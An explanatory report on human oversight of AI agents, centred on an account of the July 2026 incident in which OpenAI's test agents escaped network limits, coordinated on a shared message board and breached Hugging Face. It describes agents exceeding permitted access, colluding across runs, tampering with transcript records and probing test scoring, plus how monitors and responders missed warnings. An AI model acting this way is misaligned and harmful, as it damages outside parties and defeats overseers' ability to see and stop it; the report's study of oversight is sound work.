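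Many logs are much shorter than this one, and a refund might take a minute to review. Because review time varies so much, an organisation that says "a person reviews the agent's work" should also say how many runs that person reads and how long each review takes.

### What Article 14 asks of overseers

Article 14 of the EU AI Act will soon require some organisations to ensure that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems while they are in use. These people must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, watch for anomalies, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They are also expected to remain aware of automation bias. These requirements are close to Passi and Singh's four conditions.

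These duties don't apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amending law moved the high-risk obligations to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. They would probably not cover a shop's refund agent but would cover many systems that screen job applicants.

Article 14 requires oversight to suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting, but it doesn't require anyone to read every log. Reading 1.2% of runs could therefore be enough for one system and far too little for another. If an agent rejected 1,000 job applicants a day and a supervisor read 12 of the runs, an unfair rejection would probably go unnoticed unless the applicant complained or some other check caught it.

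Dhanorkar and colleagues expect the law to clash with the shortcuts developers use. An organisation could train its supervisors about automation bias and give them a stop button, and they might still approve nearly everything. Most testers in Anthropic's study approved a dangerous command even though they knew they were being evaluated. An employer could get better evidence of whether supervision works by occasionally planting a harmless fault among the runs, as Anthropic did with its prompts, and recording how often the supervisor catches it.

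## What the agent incidents of 2026 show about monitoring

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI took nine days to discover that its own agents were responsible. The supervisors described so far had a run or an approval prompt to review, but in this case the evidence was spread across more than a thousand runs and two companies.

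### Attack, disclosure and attribution

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit known flaws in software. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident (August 2026), the company had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities and had meant to keep the agents off the internet. The agents reached the internet on 8 July and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had improvised inside a shared internal service, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

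Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* describes how the company's staff rebuilt a timeline of what the attacker had done, covering about 17,600 logged events. They used a language model on their own hardware so that the stolen credentials in the logs never left the company. But they still didn't know which model had powered the agents, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

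OpenAI had the agents' transcripts but had received no alert about the attack on Hugging Face. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attacker had reached OpenAI's data. Two days later, a security alert went off about the agents' activity inside OpenAI's own systems. Investigators then found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. Hugging Face's investigation had also turned up the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents were probably involved and announced this the next day.

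The companies made the connection through details that appeared in both sets of records. Similarly, a reviewer can use an order number to match the refund agent's tool call to the payment service's record. Developers could also attach a run identifier to every request an agent sends to an outside system, although an agent that has escaped its controls might omit the identifier.

### The warnings before the attack

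OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports. The technical report describes three occasions before the attack when people at OpenAI saw part of the problem, and one afterwards:

| Date | What people at OpenAI could see | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | No response described |
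| 27 June | An alert about unusual network activity, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run and a message board | Advised that the run didn't need to stop |
| 5 July | An alert after an outage, and evidence that agents had administrator access to the shared service | Took the service offline, rebuilt it and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual account activity | Began stopping the runs five and a half hours later |

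In the May case, the evidence existed, but OpenAI seems to have missed it because it had concentrated its monitoring of reasoning text on agents that wrote code for its staff, not on research runs. Although reasoning text can conceal a lot, these agents were often blunt in theirs. In July, one wrote "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board", so even a keyword search might have found some of the activity.

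On 27 June the recording, the alert and the diagnosis all worked, but the run continued. OpenAI doesn't explain whether the on-call staff thought the activity was harmless or doubted that they had the authority to stop a test. If they doubted their authority, no display could have fixed that. OpenAI has since promised to clarify who can decide to pause or end a run.

The problem on 5 July had more to do with how information was displayed. Responders had found the message board a week earlier, but the leaders of the incident response didn't know about it or what the communication between agents meant. An incident page that listed earlier alerts about the same service would have shown them the June finding. They might still have restarted the tests, but they would have known that the agents were sharing what they learned.

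OpenAI was also slow to stop the agents after deciding to do so. By 23 July, staff had reported that every run using the model family mainly responsible was shut down. They then found another version of the model, which they shut down on 29 July. A stop button on each run's page doesn't help much if nobody has a list of the runs to stop. OpenAI is now building tools that can halt all runs of a given test or type of agent.

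### How investigators rebuilt the events

METR sent two staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. They worked from a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts. The board held 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files that agents had split into hundreds or thousands of pieces. The investigators reassembled the files, then traced messages to the agents that had written and read them.

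The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. OpenAI could retrieve exact times for a small sample but not for the whole collection in the time available. The investigators therefore looked for points where the time appeared in a transcript, for example because the agent had run a command that displayed the date, and spaced the actions between those points evenly.

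To test this method, they hid known times and estimated them from their neighbours. The median error over about 139,000 cases was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. But the worst was about nine hours off, and the test over-represented stretches with many known times. A navigator for several agents needs a common clock, which is much easier to store than to rebuild.

The investigators also had to check whether they had the right transcripts. OpenAI first gave them about 285, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators took random messages from the board and found that most of the agents that wrote them were missing from the transcripts. OpenAI repeated the check and estimated that the set contained about 30% of the relevant agent activity. It then supplied a larger set, based on a simple search for the board's location. Using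 this set, the investigators traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that produced them and another six to an agent that had probably written them.

A shop could copy this check. It would take 100 refunds from the payment service's records and look for the trace of the run that made each one. If ten had no trace, the shop's traces would be missing about a tenth of the refunds, and any error rate computed from them would be suspect. The shop could not find this gap by starting from the traces, because the missing runs would not be among them.

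In at least 96 transcripts, agents had also tampered with the record of a tool call, so the transcript didn't show what had really happened. All the cases METR found were small and obvious experiments, but it couldn't rule out better-hidden ones. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors ultimately receive. The two organisations may mean different logs, but neither report explains the difference. A reviewer needs to know which system wrote each record and whether the agent could have reached it. For example, OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a day after agents had gained control of the systems that stored it.

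The transcripts were often many millions of tokens long. One million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, or about 50 hours of reading, so the investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the analysis, even though it was one of the two models in the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol missed a large amount of data in an early chart, and its summary of one malicious action omitted the fact that it was malicious. The investigators corrected the mistakes they found but expect that others remain.

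### What one run can't show

A reviewer reading one of these transcripts could have seen the agent find the message board and ask for help, but not how many other agents were doing the same or where their instructions came from. One agent sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Of 30 randomly chosen runs, nine had received work from this agent, either directly or through others. In any one of those nine, the agent's instructions could have looked like a request from an unknown sender.

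The investigators also misunderstood the name "PHASEONE", which appeared throughout the messages. They thought it was a stage of a project until their third visit, when they learned that an agent called itself that.

Some behaviour also makes little sense when viewed in a single run. Agents volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own chance of passing the test, because the results might help the other agents. Such a run looks like a clumsy failure, and a scanner that sorted runs by outcome could classify it as an ordinary crash.

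This can mislead a reviewer even without any hacking. Suppose, in an invented example from the shop, that all the refund agents can read and edit a shared page of notes. In run A, the agent can't find the rule for holidays, so it guesses and writes "late refunds allowed until 15 April" on the page. In run B, the agent reads the note and pays a late refund. Run B's trace shows a rule, its source and a payment that follows the rule, so a reviewer would probably approve it. After 40 more runs like this, 40 more payments seem to confirm the note, but they all depend on run A's guess.

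A view across runs would need to show the shared page as a separate object, with a line from each edit to every run that read it. It would also need fixed run identifiers, in case agents invent names, and one clock for all the runs. The reviewer could then trace run B's payment back to run A.

OpenAI had given all these agents access to the same service for installing software, so sharing it wasn't suspicious in itself, but leaving messages for one another was unusual. METR inspected the other entries in the part of the service that held the board and found that fewer than 5% looked like ordinary use. If someone had charted the service's contents by then, the chart would have looked very odd.

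Grouping the runs by task might have provided another clue. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, some of which may be impossible. These 198 tasks were 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents were also more likely to use the board the longer they worked. A supervisor with limited time could have started with long runs on unsolved tasks, although this is much easier to recommend now than it would have been in June.

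The view should also record when and why runs end. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all those METR had identified as the main coordinators of the attack. METR couldn't find out why. Activity fell sharply well before Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on the 13th, so someone looking only at a chart of the attack could easily attribute the drop to a security measure that nobody had taken yet.

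### Monitoring a sequence of actions

On 20 July, the day it linked its agents to Hugging Face, OpenAI published an account of a different problem. According to *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), a model trained for long tasks had failed in new ways during limited internal use, and OpenAI's pre-deployment tests hadn't caught these failures. The company paused access. Before restoring some of it, OpenAI built new tests, gave users more visibility and control, and added "trajectory-level monitoring", which looks at a run's actions as a sequence.

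The double refund shows why it can help to monitor the sequence of actions. If the agent may pay up to $100 without approval, a monitor that checks one action at a time would allow two $80 payments for the same order, because each is within the limit. A monitor that reads the sequence can detect that the agent has paid twice.

But if two agents each pay $80 for that order in separate runs, each sequence contains one permitted payment. Similarly, in the July attack, one agent found Hugging Face credentials and posted them for others to use. OpenAI plans to escalate cases of unauthorised coordination between runs, but its monitors will have to connect the runs to detect it.

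OpenAI's evidence on how well its monitoring works is weak. In its incident report, OpenAI claims that its current monitor of reasoning and actions would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach, but it gives no supporting data or false-alarm rate. OpenAI expanded this monitoring after the incident but doesn't state whether it tuned the monitor on the incident's transcripts. If it did, the incident is a poor test of the monitor. In preliminary experiments, a separate system that has a second model review risky tool calls flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. That result also lacks a false-alarm rate, which is an important omission because Mohl and colleagues' scanners flagged almost every run of a hacking test.

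An earlier warning might not have helped, since the 27 June alert already came two weeks before the breach. OpenAI's new rule for responders may therefore matter more than the monitor. OpenAI now expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. In June, the run continued unless somebody found a reason to stop it.

OpenAI also aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging something, so a pause could take about an hour. On 11 July, agents posted Hugging Face's credentials to the board 26 minutes after first extracting data from its servers. A pause that took an hour would have come too late to prevent that, but more than ten hours before an agent first ran its own commands on those servers. If most alerts are false, the rule will often stop experiments needlessly, and staff who keep interrupting their colleagues' work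 may feel pressure to clear alerts quickly.

### Delays of months

Nine days is short compared with two other cases. In an incident involving Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, the access happened in June, OpenAI discovered it in August and the government received notice in September. A system that deletes its logs after 30 days would have had no record of the access by August. The delay between discovery and notice matters too, because an organisation that doesn't know about an incident has no reason to preserve its own records.

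Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured security tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency (July 2026). The three to four months between the tests and the disclosure are an upper limit on how long detection took, since a company may know about a breach before announcing it. How the company finds out matters as much as when, because a breach found by searching old transcripts was recorded but not noticed, while one reported by the victim may never have triggered an alert at the developer.

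### How far to trust the reports

OpenAI, whose agents caused the Hugging Face incident, wrote the main account of its own response. METR took no payment beyond free use of OpenAI's models, but OpenAI set the dates METR could examine and could redact non-public information. The agreed scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and response. METR acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected some drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes the broader inquiries METR would like, which would examine how training produced the behaviour and could take weeks or months.

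Even with these limits, an outside investigation can change the explanation of an incident. OpenAI describes the agents as trying to cheat by finding solutions online, but METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked. Published reports also change over time. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach points out that OpenAI later updated its report to include the use of four accounts on outside services, and argues that dated corrections preserve a record of what each organisation knew and when. A company's internal incident page should keep its earlier versions for the same reason.

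Like all incident reports, these cover only what somebody noticed. Hugging Face caught an attack that involved tens of thousands of actions over a weekend, but an agent that read one file it shouldn't have might never appear in a report.

The reports also don't show what a better dashboard would have caught, since their readers already know which alert mattered. In a fairer test, researchers would give security staff the records as they stood on 27 June, mixed with records from weeks when nothing went wrong, and ask which runs they would stop. Half the staff would have a view across runs, and the other half would see one run at a time. The researchers would need to count both the harmless and the dangerous runs each group stopped.
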